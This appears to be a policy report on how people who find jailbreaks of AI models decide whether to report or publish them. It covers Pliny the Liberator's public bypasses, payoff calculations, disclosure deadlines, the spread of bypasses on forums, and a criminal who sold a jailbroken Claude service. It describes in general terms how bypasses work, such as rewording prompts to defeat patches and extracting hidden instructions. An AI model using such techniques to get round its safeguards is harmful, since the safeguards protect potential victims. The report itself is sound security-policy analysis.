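Some finders publish because they want to reach people other than the developer. One participant in the interviews worried that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, believed he had his models under control, and that other people would believe it too. This participant wanted them to see that safeguards "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Another wanted to warn programmers not to build some applications, because nobody knew how to stop attackers from hijacking them. A private report can't do either, even if the developer fixes the bypass the same day.

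Publication can also put pressure on a developer. Customers and journalists ask about a bypass they have read about, and the company may act faster as a result. But a developer in a hurry is more likely to block the exact prompt in the post than the technique behind it, so the technique may still work after the fix.

Other activists think the safeguards themselves are wrong. Several interviewees doubted that offensive text, which most press coverage focused on at the time, was what people should worry about. One saw no great problem with a chatbot being rude to a user who had tricked it into rudeness, as long as nobody else saw the answer. Finders who believe this won't see much harm in publishing a way to get offensive output.

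Secret restrictions cause particular resentment. Fortune (2026) reported on a restriction in Fable 5 that weakened some answers without notice to the user. Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics said people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. Users do get a notice when Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards switch them to a weaker model.

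Someone who finds a way around a restriction they object to has no reason to tell Anthropic, which already knows the restriction exists and would use the report to strengthen it. Better forms and higher rewards won't persuade this person to report, because they disagree with the company about what it should block.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, is the best-known publisher of bypasses and has most of these motives. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m., according to VentureBeat (2024), Pliny posted a prompt on X that got past the model's restrictions. Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it.

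In an interview with VentureBeat, Pliny said "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something", and described each new bypass as a personal victory over companies with far more researchers and money. Pliny also called safeguards "relatively fruitless" and said that removing them made models more useful for tasks such as humour and medical or financial analysis. On this view, posting bypasses is a public service that does part of the companies' work.

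By Pliny's account, the companies had given little reason to stop. Some had contacted Pliny and were "quite impressed". None had banned Pliny's accounts, though several had sent warnings. Pliny was also doing contract work that included red-teaming, so the reputation was probably worth some money.

Pliny also said that no developer had ever fully fixed one of these bypasses, and that a few retries or a small change of wording always got them working again. VentureBeat said that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt, but both statements can be true if the patch stopped only that wording. Pliny's claim was a fair argument in 2024 that safeguards were futile. The argument is weaker now, at least for the best-protected models, because far fewer of 0DIN's known techniques worked on Fable 5 than on earlier Claude models.

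Pliny also argues that restricting the output of closed models is futile because openly available models are close behind them. This is right for abilities that open models already have, but it doesn't justify publishing a bypass that unlocks something no open model can do. Those are the bypasses that developers most want to hear about privately.

Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* covers Pliny's falling-out with Anthropic over a public challenge to break the company's classifiers. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* dates the interview to 16 December 2025 and summarises Pliny's account. In that account, Pliny ran into a fault in the challenge's interface, then called on Anthropic to release the data it had collected from participants. Pliny also complained that the automated judge made mistakes and that the company changed the criteria for success, and ultimately did not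 take part in a $30,000 bounty.

The podcast gives only Pliny's side, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep the data private, since any successful attempts in it would have been working bypasses. Still, the episode shows a skilled finder turning down a large reward because the data would stay private. Pliny also helps lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who, according to Latent Space, are not interested if they can't open-source the data. A bigger reward under the same terms would probably not have changed their minds.

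In June 2026, shortly after the release of Fable 5, Pliny posted on X that this model too was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek, the evidence was screenshots of output about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what Pliny said were the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only got the model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, and had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It added that some of the output hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

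Some of the disagreement is about words. Refusal training is a safeguard, so if even some of the screenshots came from Fable 5, Pliny did get past one layer of protection, but that is much less than removing the model's restrictions in general. The claim that some output came from elsewhere is plausible because Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and a user could mistake one model's answer for the other's. Only Anthropic can check this in its logs, so outsiders have to decide whether to believe Anthropic, which is defending its product, or Pliny, who has a reputation to maintain.

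The dispute doesn't seem to have done Pliny's reputation much harm. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Bruce Schneier (2026), one of the most widely read writers on security, wrote that the model's cyber safeguards were "bypassed within days". He may have meant Amazon's bypass, but a commenter on the post credited Pliny. On social media, a finder can win an argument with a developer even if the developer never accepts the claim.

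In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal bypass but did not publish it, to avoid "more model bans". The phrase refers to the June order, after which Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. Pliny and 40,000 members of an associated Discord community use these models, so the order had given even a committed publisher something to lose. Outsiders can't test a technique they haven't seen, so the claim is weaker evidence than a disputed set of screenshots. Unless Pliny also told the developer, keeping quiet protected the model from a government ban but did not make it safer.

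### Comparing the payoffs

A finder's choice can be described as a comparison between the total benefits and drawbacks of publishing and those of reporting privately. Finding the bypass takes the same time either way, so the only time that affects the comparison is the extra time needed to report it.

- **Private report:** (chance of acceptance × reward) + credit − time − legal risk
- **Publication:** reputation − the risks of publishing

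This example uses the $30,000 bounty that Pliny sat out, and every other number is invented. Suppose the finder has a 10% chance of getting into the programme and having the bypass accepted. The confidentiality agreement rules out public credit. Applying, writing the report and answering questions takes 40 hours, which the finder values at $50 an hour, and the finder counts the legal risk as a $500 cost. The private report then has an expected value of $3,000 − $2,000 − $500, or $500.

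Suppose also that publishing would improve the finder's reputation by an amount worth $4,000, mostly through future work, and that the risk of losing an account or getting into other trouble reduces that value by $1,500. Publishing is then worth $2,500, and the finder posts the bypass. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change | Private report | Publication |
|---|---|---|
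| None | $500 | $2,500 |
| Reporting takes 10 hours instead of 40 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| The reward rises to $50,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| The chance of acceptance rises to 20% | $3,500 | $2,500 |
| The finder can claim credit after the fix, worth $3,000 | $3,500 | $2,500 |
| The bypass is out of scope | −$2,500 | $2,500 |

A shorter reporting form helps but isn't enough by itself. Raising the reward by two-thirds only makes private reporting as attractive as publishing, because the finder still expects to be turned down nine times out of ten. Private reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of acceptance passes about 17%. Crediting the finder also makes it the better choice, and is the cheapest of these changes for the developer.

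When a bypass is out of scope, the finder has no chance of getting a reward, however large, so reporting costs $2,500 and brings in nothing. Someone who finds a bypass in a Google or Meta model and wants payment from the developer is in roughly this position.

For a finder with a large following, publication might bring $20,000 in reputation instead of $4,000. They would then need a 70% chance of acceptance before the $30,000 bounty became the better choice. Bounties are therefore most likely to attract people who don't yet have an audience, but developers mostly choose participants by their experience.

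Developers could also try to make publication riskier by banning accounts or threatening to sue. In the example, if the risks of publishing rose from $1,500 to $5,000, the finder would lose $1,000 by publishing and would do better to report privately. But the finder can also do nothing, at no cost. If the bypass is out of scope, doing nothing is then the best of the three choices, and the developer never learns of a bypass that would otherwise have been published.

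The comparison leaves out conscience. Many finders would be horrified if someone used their bypass to hurt people, and would see that risk as a strong reason not to publish. Some would also be glad to see the bypass fixed, which can make an unpaid report worthwhile. These motives are probably strongest for the most dangerous bypasses, and they best explain why anyone would use a programme like Anthropic's for cyber bypasses, which pays nothing. The comparison also fits Pliny badly, because someone who wants all the data to be public gains very little from a private report, however much it pays.

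### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to make four changes immediately. The first is to narrow their confidentiality agreements. Under this proposal, an agreement would cover the full prompts and the harmful output, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the bypass or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments about the bypass, along with any other developer whose models have the same weakness. This would give finders who report privately the credit they now lack.

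Developers should also publish their criteria for a severe bypass and let finders appeal to an independent expert. Good finders' reports would then be more likely to be accepted, and finders with a weak bypass could see in advance that it doesn't meet the criteria and skip reporting it.

Third, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every leading developer to have a permanent, public reporting channel that pays and covers many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some bounties have run for only a month or two and covered one product.

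Developers should regularly share data on bypasses and on what works against them, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged such an agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they do.

The longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would handle reports for the whole industry. A finder would report a bypass once. The clearinghouse would check the finder's identity, grade the bypass on a scale that all the leading developers helped write, and bring in outside specialists to judge whether output that looked dangerous actually was. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before anything became public.

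Afterwards it would help the finder publish with proper credit, and it would pay them a bounty from a fund the developers contributed to. It would also publish statistics for each model on how many bypasses people had found, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. At present no outsider can compare developers in this way.

This is a larger job than CERT/CC does now, mainly because of the grading and the payments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard the FLARE-AI reporting tool as an early step towards it. They also list other organisations with overlapping proposals, including the think tank Center for a New American Security and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

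### Objections to the proposals

Google's view that bypasses need long-term work is an argument against any programme for individual reports. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of bypasses. If they are right, developers need individual reports.

Developers can also defend broad confidentiality agreements as protection against finders who disclose a bypass too early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, so their version would still keep prompts and harmful output secret. They object to agreements that continue after the danger has passed and, in their view, mostly protect the developer's reputation. Deciding when the danger has passed is hard, since even a general description can help other people find the bypass.

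The same compromise would not satisfy the people who most want openness. BT6 wants the data released, but the proposed agreements would keep the most important part of it secret. A clearinghouse that checks identities would also put off finders who work under pseudonyms. Pliny and a colleague, who had their voices altered for the Latent Space interview, would presumably not want to send identity documents to an organisation funded by AI companies.

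Since June 2026, it has been harder to argue for telling governments automatically. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want officials to know about serious bypasses so that developers can't hide them. But automatic notification would give a finder worried about "more model bans" a new reason not to use the clearinghouse, and a developer a new reason to argue that a bypass was trivial. The proposal might work better if the clearinghouse included its severity grade in the report to officials, who had no such grade in June.

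The clearinghouse would also hold working bypasses for every major model, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no copies by default. That would be harder for an organisation that grades reports, tracks fixes and pays rewards, although it could delete the prompts once the developers had confirmed their fixes.

The most serious objection is that developers would have to agree to all this. They would pay for the bounties and help write the grading scale, which would give them influence over a body meant to be independent of them. The companies with the weakest safeguards would also have the most to lose from published comparisons. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A clearinghouse without Meta and SpaceXAI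 would miss many of the bypasses that most need fixing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think pressure from regulators and the threat of lawsuits will give developers a growing reason to take part in the clearinghouse. In the same article, they also argue that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore reports, so as not to create a record of what they knew. Both could be true, because a developer can fairly safely ignore an email that nobody else knows about, but not a report that an independent body has dated, graded and sent to the developer's competitors. The fear of lawsuits would then encourage cooperation only once the clearinghouse existed, so it wouldn't help anyone set it up.

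There is also little direct evidence that better channels would persuade people to stop publishing. Anthropic's open programme for cyber bypasses in Fable 5 offers a way to test this, because it lets finders publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. Researchers could collect public posts about cyber bypasses and compare how often finders had told the developer first for Fable 5 and for models without such a programme. If the proportions were similar, the main obstacle to private reporting would probably be something other than the publication terms, such as the lack of payment or the fact that posting is more fun.

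## Deciding when to publish and how much

A finder who wants to publish a bypass has to decide separately when to publish it and how much detail to include. For example, the finder could tell only the developer on the first day, publish an outline of the bypass two months later, and never publish the exact prompts.

### The options

The finder has the same choices about timing as in ordinary software: full disclosure, coordinated disclosure or silence. Coordinated disclosure without a fixed deadline lets a developer delay publication forever by never fixing the bypass. If there is a deadline, the finder may end up publishing while the bypass still works.

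The amount of detail matters at least as much as the date:

| Level of detail | What readers learn | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone got past a named model's safeguards | Knowledge that it is possible |
| Outline | Breadth, success rate, kind of output, whether the fix works | A rough idea of where to look |
| Technique | How the bypass works in general | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild it |
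| Everything | The exact prompts and the model's answers | A working bypass, and perhaps dangerous information |

Government evaluators favour publishing something close to an outline of the bypass. UK AISI summarises an article by its Canadian counterpart as a case for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are open about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous test data and insights into bypasses. Withholding this material prevents misuse and keeps the tests out of training data, where a model could learn the answers without becoming safer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should specify which risks they tested for and the contexts in which the results hold. For a bypass, this means naming the model version, the access route and the kinds of request that worked.

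Readers can't check a bypass if the finder publishes only an outline. The finder can ask a coordinator or an independent expert to confirm the result. They can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. If the report comes out later, the hash proves that the finder had already written it, but not that the bypass worked.

### Transluce's policy as a worked example

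The first version of Transluce's disclosure policy, dated 27 August 2026, covers both when to disclose and how much detail to give. Transluce wants to warn developers early where this would reduce harm, but it also wants to stay free to publish its research and hold developers to account, and these aims can conflict.

For a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, such as a universal bypass, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer. Transluce and the developer can agree on a later date if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the bypass may work on other systems, Transluce may also notify the developers of those systems and other platforms that host the affected model.

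Behavioural flaws have no standard waiting period. These flaws include most weaknesses in safeguards, as well as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bad responses about mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. Publication makes more sense when it would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

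The policy allows several exceptions:

- **Hazardous information.** Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for biological weapons, especially when nobody can patch the system. It may give the developer more detail than the public.
- **Later testing.** It may keep some attack prompts private so that it can check whether the developer fixed the whole problem or only the published examples.
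- **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- **Binding agreements.** A confidentiality agreement that Transluce signed to get special access may prevent it from following the policy.
- **Privacy.** It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to treat researchers better. But criminals could use an unfixed bypass to harm people who had no part in the developer's behaviour. The exception could also apply widely, since only about a fifth of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied offered safe harbour. For a dangerous bypass, it would be better to warn even a hostile developer, through a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.

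The exception for binding agreements is harder to avoid. Evaluators with special access are well placed to find serious problems, but also the most likely to have signed away control over publication. Longpre and Appel call contracted research "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for evaluators with no contract with the developer. By that definition, an evaluation under such an agreement isn't fully third-party, although they acknowledge grey areas.

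### AEF-1 and the evaluator's independence

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce says requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. The 60-day limit appears to be Transluce's own choice. Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, so its compliance with AEF-1 is less of an outside check than it may seem.

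A disclosure policy with so much discretion depends on the independence of the people applying it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on independence are too weak. Its checklist question about staff employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses those who have just left or are about to join. In an assessment of Anthropic before its public listing, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

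None of this shows that an evaluator delayed publication as a favour. But an evaluator who hopes for a job with a developer, or wants access to its next model, has a reason to agree when the developer asks for another month before publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, asks for full editorial control and openness about methods, findings and the terms of access. Editorial control is much weaker if the company can still choose the publication date.

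### Deadlines in other policies

People who look for flaws in other companies' systems often set a date for publishing what they find. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of SplxAI, an AI security firm, gives vendors 90 days. SplxAI publishes immediately if a fix comes out sooner, and allows more time if the vendor is communicating well and actively working on the problem.

Companies that receive reports tend to want more control over publication. In its *Responsible disclosure policy*, the security firm HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own systems to give at least 90 days' written notice before telling anyone else. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires researchers to keep their findings confidential until they and the AI developer have agreed on disclosure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI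 finds in other people's software, also usually makes publication depend on the vendor's consent.

| Policy | Whose systems | When publication can happen |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Other organisations' | 45 days after the first report, with some exceptions |
| Transluce | Other developers' | Generally within 60 days of notice |
| Project Zero | Google's and other companies' | After 90 days, or up to 30 days later if there is a fix in time |
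| SplxAI | Other vendors' | After 90 days, or as soon as there is a fix |
| HiddenLayer | Its own | At least 90 days after written notice |
| OpenAI | Other people's software | Usually once the vendor or maintainer consents |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Its own | Once the company and the researcher agree |

Most of these rules are for ordinary security vulnerabilities, but Transluce's explicitly covers bypasses. Sixty days looks long enough to fix many bypasses. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the government order in June 2026, though few developers will be in such a hurry. Retraining the model itself could take longer, which is a good reason to allow extensions. SplxAI's rule of publishing as soon as there is a fix is riskier for a bypass, because the finder needs a week or two to check whether rewording the prompt gets around the fix.

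*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, argues that existing disclosure timelines weren't designed for a flaw in a leading model, which could affect hundreds of millions of people through products built on it. A mistake does more harm at that scale, but scale alone doesn't justify a longer deadline, because the developer of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once. The number of people affected is a better reason to also notify companies that have added their own safeguards to the model.

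### The economics of deadlines

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses an economic model in which a public-interest body, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for patching but bears only part of the damage that attacks do to its customers, so it usually patches later than would be best for society. The public body can reduce the damage by shortening the period of secrecy, which pushes the vendor to work faster. In the model, a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

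A hypothetical example shows why the length of the wait before publishing matters. Suppose a few attackers already know of a flaw and do $1,000 of damage a day. If someone publishes the flaw before it is fixed, the damage rises to $10,000 a day. The vendor would take 120 days to fix it without pressure but could finish in 60, and the fix would end all the damage.

| Deadline | Day of the fix | Damage before publication | Damage between publication and fix | Total |
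|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| 90 days | 90 | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| 30 days | 60 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $330,000 |

The best deadline is the shortest one the vendor can meet. A deadline 30 days too long costs $30,000, while one 30 days too short costs $270,000. A finder can't tell how fast the vendor can work, so it is sensible to start with a moderate deadline and extend it if the vendor shows real progress.

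*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a different problem, in which the vendor's update reveals the flaw and some users may choose not to install it. Disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers need few resources to search for unknown flaws. If searching takes more resources, the update may reveal a flaw they would never have found, which they can use against anyone who hasn't updated.

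*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared real attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The effect was larger when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. But the total volume of attacks was no higher, so full disclosure seems to make attackers act earlier rather than more often. Earlier attacks can still do more damage, because fewer users have installed the patch.

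### Whether the results apply to bypasses

The argument for pressuring developers applies at least as strongly to bypasses. If a criminal uses a bypassed model to attack a hospital that isn't the developer's customer, the developer bears even less of the damage than an ordinary software vendor would, so it has less reason to hurry unless someone sets a deadline.

However, the hospital can't patch the AI model, and switching its own staff to another chatbot wouldn't protect it. In Arora and colleagues' disclosure model, the period of secrecy should be shorter when users can protect themselves before the patch arrives. Potential victims of a bypass usually can't, so telling them early does them little good.

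The economic models are less useful when a fix is only partial. In the example above, suppose the fix prevents 90% of the damage. If the technique stays secret, damage falls from $1,000 to $100 a day. If the finder then publishes the whole technique, damage rises to 10% of $10,000, or $1,000 a day, which cancels the benefit of the fix, and there is no later patch to wait for. With a fix that prevents 99%, damage after publication would be $100 a day. A finder should therefore measure how well the fix works before deciding how much detail to publish.

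Software-style disclosure deadlines, where a researcher tells the developer first and publishes after a set time, are better suited to an outline of a bypass than to the full technique. An outline can show that the developer was slow to act, which preserves most of the pressure, without giving everyone a bypass that still sometimes works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements that make the same distinction.

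Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so publishing a powerful new technique would increase the harm done with those copies for as long as people used them. Private notice still helps because companies that host the model can add classifiers. But many open-weight models have such weak safeguards that an attacker doesn't need a new technique. Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of attempts, and publishing that figure mainly helps people who are deciding whether to host or use the model.

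The effort needed to find a bypass matters for hosted models too. *Policy Pulse* mentions a bypass that took experts six hours to develop. Keeping it secret delays an attacker with the necessary expertise by perhaps a day. A technique that took months of specialist work deserves much more secrecy, although this also depends on how likely others are to discover it independently.

### A universal bypass in a dangerous field

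Suppose a researcher finds a technique that gets two developers' hosted models to answer most questions about biological weapons. The researcher found it outside any bounty programme, so no confidentiality agreement restricts publication.

A researcher who finds a bypass that works on two developers' models should send both developers the full technique on the same day and publish nothing yet. Even a bare announcement would encourage attackers to look for the bypass, and the public could do nothing to protect itself. A single 60-day deadline for both is sensible, because an article about one developer's fix could draw attention to the other's unfixed model. If one of them needs another two weeks to finish testing a classifier, the researcher should wait.

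After the fixes, the researcher should publish an outline: the affected versions, how broad the bypass was, its success rates before and after the fixes, and when each developer received the report, replied and made changes. This lets outsiders judge the developers' response. The researcher should keep the technique, test questions and models' answers private, because a partial fix would leave some of the danger in place and the answers could be dangerous by themselves.

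If one developer ignores the report, the researcher should take it to a coordinator and to government testers such as CAISI. If the developer still hasn't responded at 60 days, the researcher can announce that it has not answered a serious safeguard report, without revealing the subject or the technique. The announcement may lead some people to probe that model, but if the researcher never publishes anything, developers learn that they can ignore the deadline.

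### A narrow bypass that reveals nothing new

A user gets a hosted model to explain how to open a cheap padlock without its key, which the model normally refuses to do. A thief could easily find the same instructions on hobbyists' websites, so keeping the answer secret for 60 days would protect nobody.

The technique could still be dangerous if it works on other subjects, so the user should try it on a few other mild requests that the model normally refuses. If it works on any of them, it may not be narrow, and the user should report it privately and let the developer test it on anything dangerous. If it fails on all of them, the user can publish everything at once, including the prompt and the success rate, and send the developer a copy the same day.

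Publishing the prompt lets other people reproduce the result and judge whether what the safeguard blocked was worth blocking. The main risk is that the developer may close the user's account for breaking its terms.

### Harmful advice to vulnerable users

In the last case, a researcher simulates 500 conversations between a chatbot and people who show signs of an eating disorder. In 60 of them (12%), the chatbot encourages the person to eat less. This failure harms the user and requires no bypass. Publishing the finding gives attackers very little, but lets users, relatives and doctors avoid the product.

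Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 such conversations a day. At the same rate, 1,200 of them would contain harmful advice, or 72,000 over 60 days. If publication would prevent 5% of these by persuading people to stop using the chatbot for this purpose, waiting 60 days would mean 3,600 more harmful conversations, compared with 840 for a two-week wait.

Two weeks' notice seems a reasonable compromise. It gives the developer time to point out mistakes in the test and perhaps make a quick improvement. The researcher should then publish the method, the model version, the failure rate and, if possible, results for competing chatbots, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem. People who received the advice before a fix still need to know that it was wrong.

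The researcher can also publish most of the test conversations after removing personal information and specific weight-loss tips that could harm vulnerable readers. Keeping 100 of the 500 private would allow a fair retest, as under Transluce's policy. The retest matters because people in crisis may never see the warning. Arora and colleagues found a similar problem in their model, where early disclosure could help users who had a workaround at the expense of those who didn't.

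## What happens to bypasses that are never reported

Some people who find a bypass never report it, whether from indifference, distrust of the developer or a wish to use it themselves. Unreported bypasses are hard to trace because they become visible only when someone posts them, sells them or gets caught using them. Outsiders can't learn about them from company statements either. On 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had received no disclosure of a worrying narrow bypass of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result, but that statement covers only what was disclosed to the company.

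### Bypasses that finders keep or share privately

Pliny the Liberator's unpublished universal bypass is a claimed example of one that its finder kept secret. There are presumably many less famous bypasses like it, but there seem to be no surveys of how many people hold them, and a survey would miss anyone who uses a bypass for crime. A bypass that its finder never uses does no harm unless someone else finds it too, and it may stop working before anyone else learns of it.

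Small groups also trade bypasses among themselves. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected posts from six servers on Discord, a chat service whose groups people join through invitation links. One set of similar bypasses took 109 days to spread from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Members had asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. Bypasses normally reached websites about 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord, so the request seems to have delayed their spread to websites by nearly three months.

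This is a single case, and the researchers found the servers through a public directory. More careful groups, including criminals who deal only with people they trust, would not appear in the data. There is no good evidence on how long a bypass stays secret within such groups.

### Spread and survival in online forums

The study by Shen and colleagues is also the most detailed measurement of how bypasses spread in public, although its data come from ChatGPT's first year. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as bypasses, mainly from the tags users had given them. Of the 803 accounts that shared bypasses, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 in 250 days.

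The researchers grouped near-identical bypasses into 131 families. Most families disappeared quickly, while a few lasted for more than half a year:

| Size of family | Average number of sources | Average number of accounts | Average time in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (about nine in ten families) | 2 | 2 | 42 days |
| Large (11 families, each with nine or more bypasses) | 7 | 24 | 208 days |

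Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt bypasses that work, and that the others soon disappear. If so, the most effective bypasses are the least likely to stay secret.

Five bypasses succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers tested it on versions of the models from March 2023, so the result doesn't show whether it worked on ChatGPT throughout that time.

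The researchers also tried their bypasses on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. About 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective bypasses, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The update mostly stopped people who copied a bypass from a website, and was much less effective against people willing to reword it.

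Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how quickly public bypasses change. They combined data from the earlier study with archived pages from a website where users voted for the bypasses that worked best. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of bypasses at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained a detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. When both detectors wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained one missed 0.3% of bypasses, compared with 4% for one that was never retrained.

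New public bypasses were therefore mostly variations on old ones, and a developer could have kept up with nearly all of them without receiving any reports. This result may not hold for skilled attackers today. The data ends in December 2023 and covers only handwritten, single-message bypasses, and Piet and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector.

Later evidence is more limited. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some bypasses that worked in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests were built from components on public forums and code repositories, which someone could find in about 15 minutes. 0DIN tested successive Claude models and found that some old techniques still worked on new versions, though fewer each time. Neither organisation measured how long a particular bypass lasted or how many people used it.

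### Sale and criminal use

In 2023 Shen and colleagues noticed that people had begun to package bypasses with models and offer them as a service. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more openly criminal example, which the security company Cato Networks had investigated. On 31 March 2026 a criminal known as Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum about bypassing the safeguards of Claude Opus models. By 21 June Trim was advertising a product on the same forum that used a bypassed Claude model to look for weaknesses in websites. Trim promised a finished report in under ten minutes, offered free access to the first 50 testers, and named partners for making money from the service.

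Trim claimed to have built the product with a $4 access key for Claude, bought from a reseller on the messaging service Telegram. Bans are a weak defence against this kind of access. If Anthropic closes the account behind the key, the buyer can get another key for a few dollars, and the closed account may belong to someone else.

Cato sees the case as an early example of a broader trend, but one seller doesn't establish a trend, and a security company has a commercial interest in finding one. Most of the details come from Trim's own posts, which show that the service was for sale but not that anyone paid for it or used it to attack a website. The service also didn't depend entirely on the bypass. It combined Claude with a model from Zhipu AI and 14 ordinary scanning tools, and the March tutorial recommended other companies' models for requests that Claude still refused.

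The tutorial was on the forum for almost three months before the product appeared. Anthropic could have tested and blocked the techniques in that time if it was watching the forum, but it isn't clear whether it was.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type of attack. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

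This is good evidence that resold access is a real problem, but weaker evidence that criminals rely on bypasses, because someone using an open model with poor safeguards may not need one. There also seems to be no reliable data on what bypasses sell for. Trim's $4 bought access to Claude, and FAR.AI's dollar figures are estimates of what it costs to find a bypass, not market prices.

### Rediscovery

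Rediscovery occurs when someone else independently finds the same flaw. The more often this happens, the less a finder protects anyone by keeping quiet, because an attacker may soon have the same bypass while the developer is still unaware of it.

Two 2017 studies give very different rates of rediscovery for software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examines about 200 privately stockpiled exploits for flaws that vendors had not known about. It estimates that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examines more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software. It estimates that at least two people independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

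Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted, and neither rate applies to all software. RAND's lower rate comes from stockpiled exploits, and people who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so it missed any that other attackers kept secret. Herr and colleagues' higher rate comes from reported flaws in popular products, where many people search the same code with similar tools.

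If others find a flaw at a constant average rate of λ times a year, the chance that at least one of them finds it within t years is 1 − exp(−λt). An annual chance of 5.7% corresponds to a λ of 0.059, and an annual chance of 20% to a λ of 0.223.

| Time since the first discovery | λ = 0.059 | λ = 0.223 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 20% |
| 2 years | 11% | 36% |
| 5 years | 25% | 67% |

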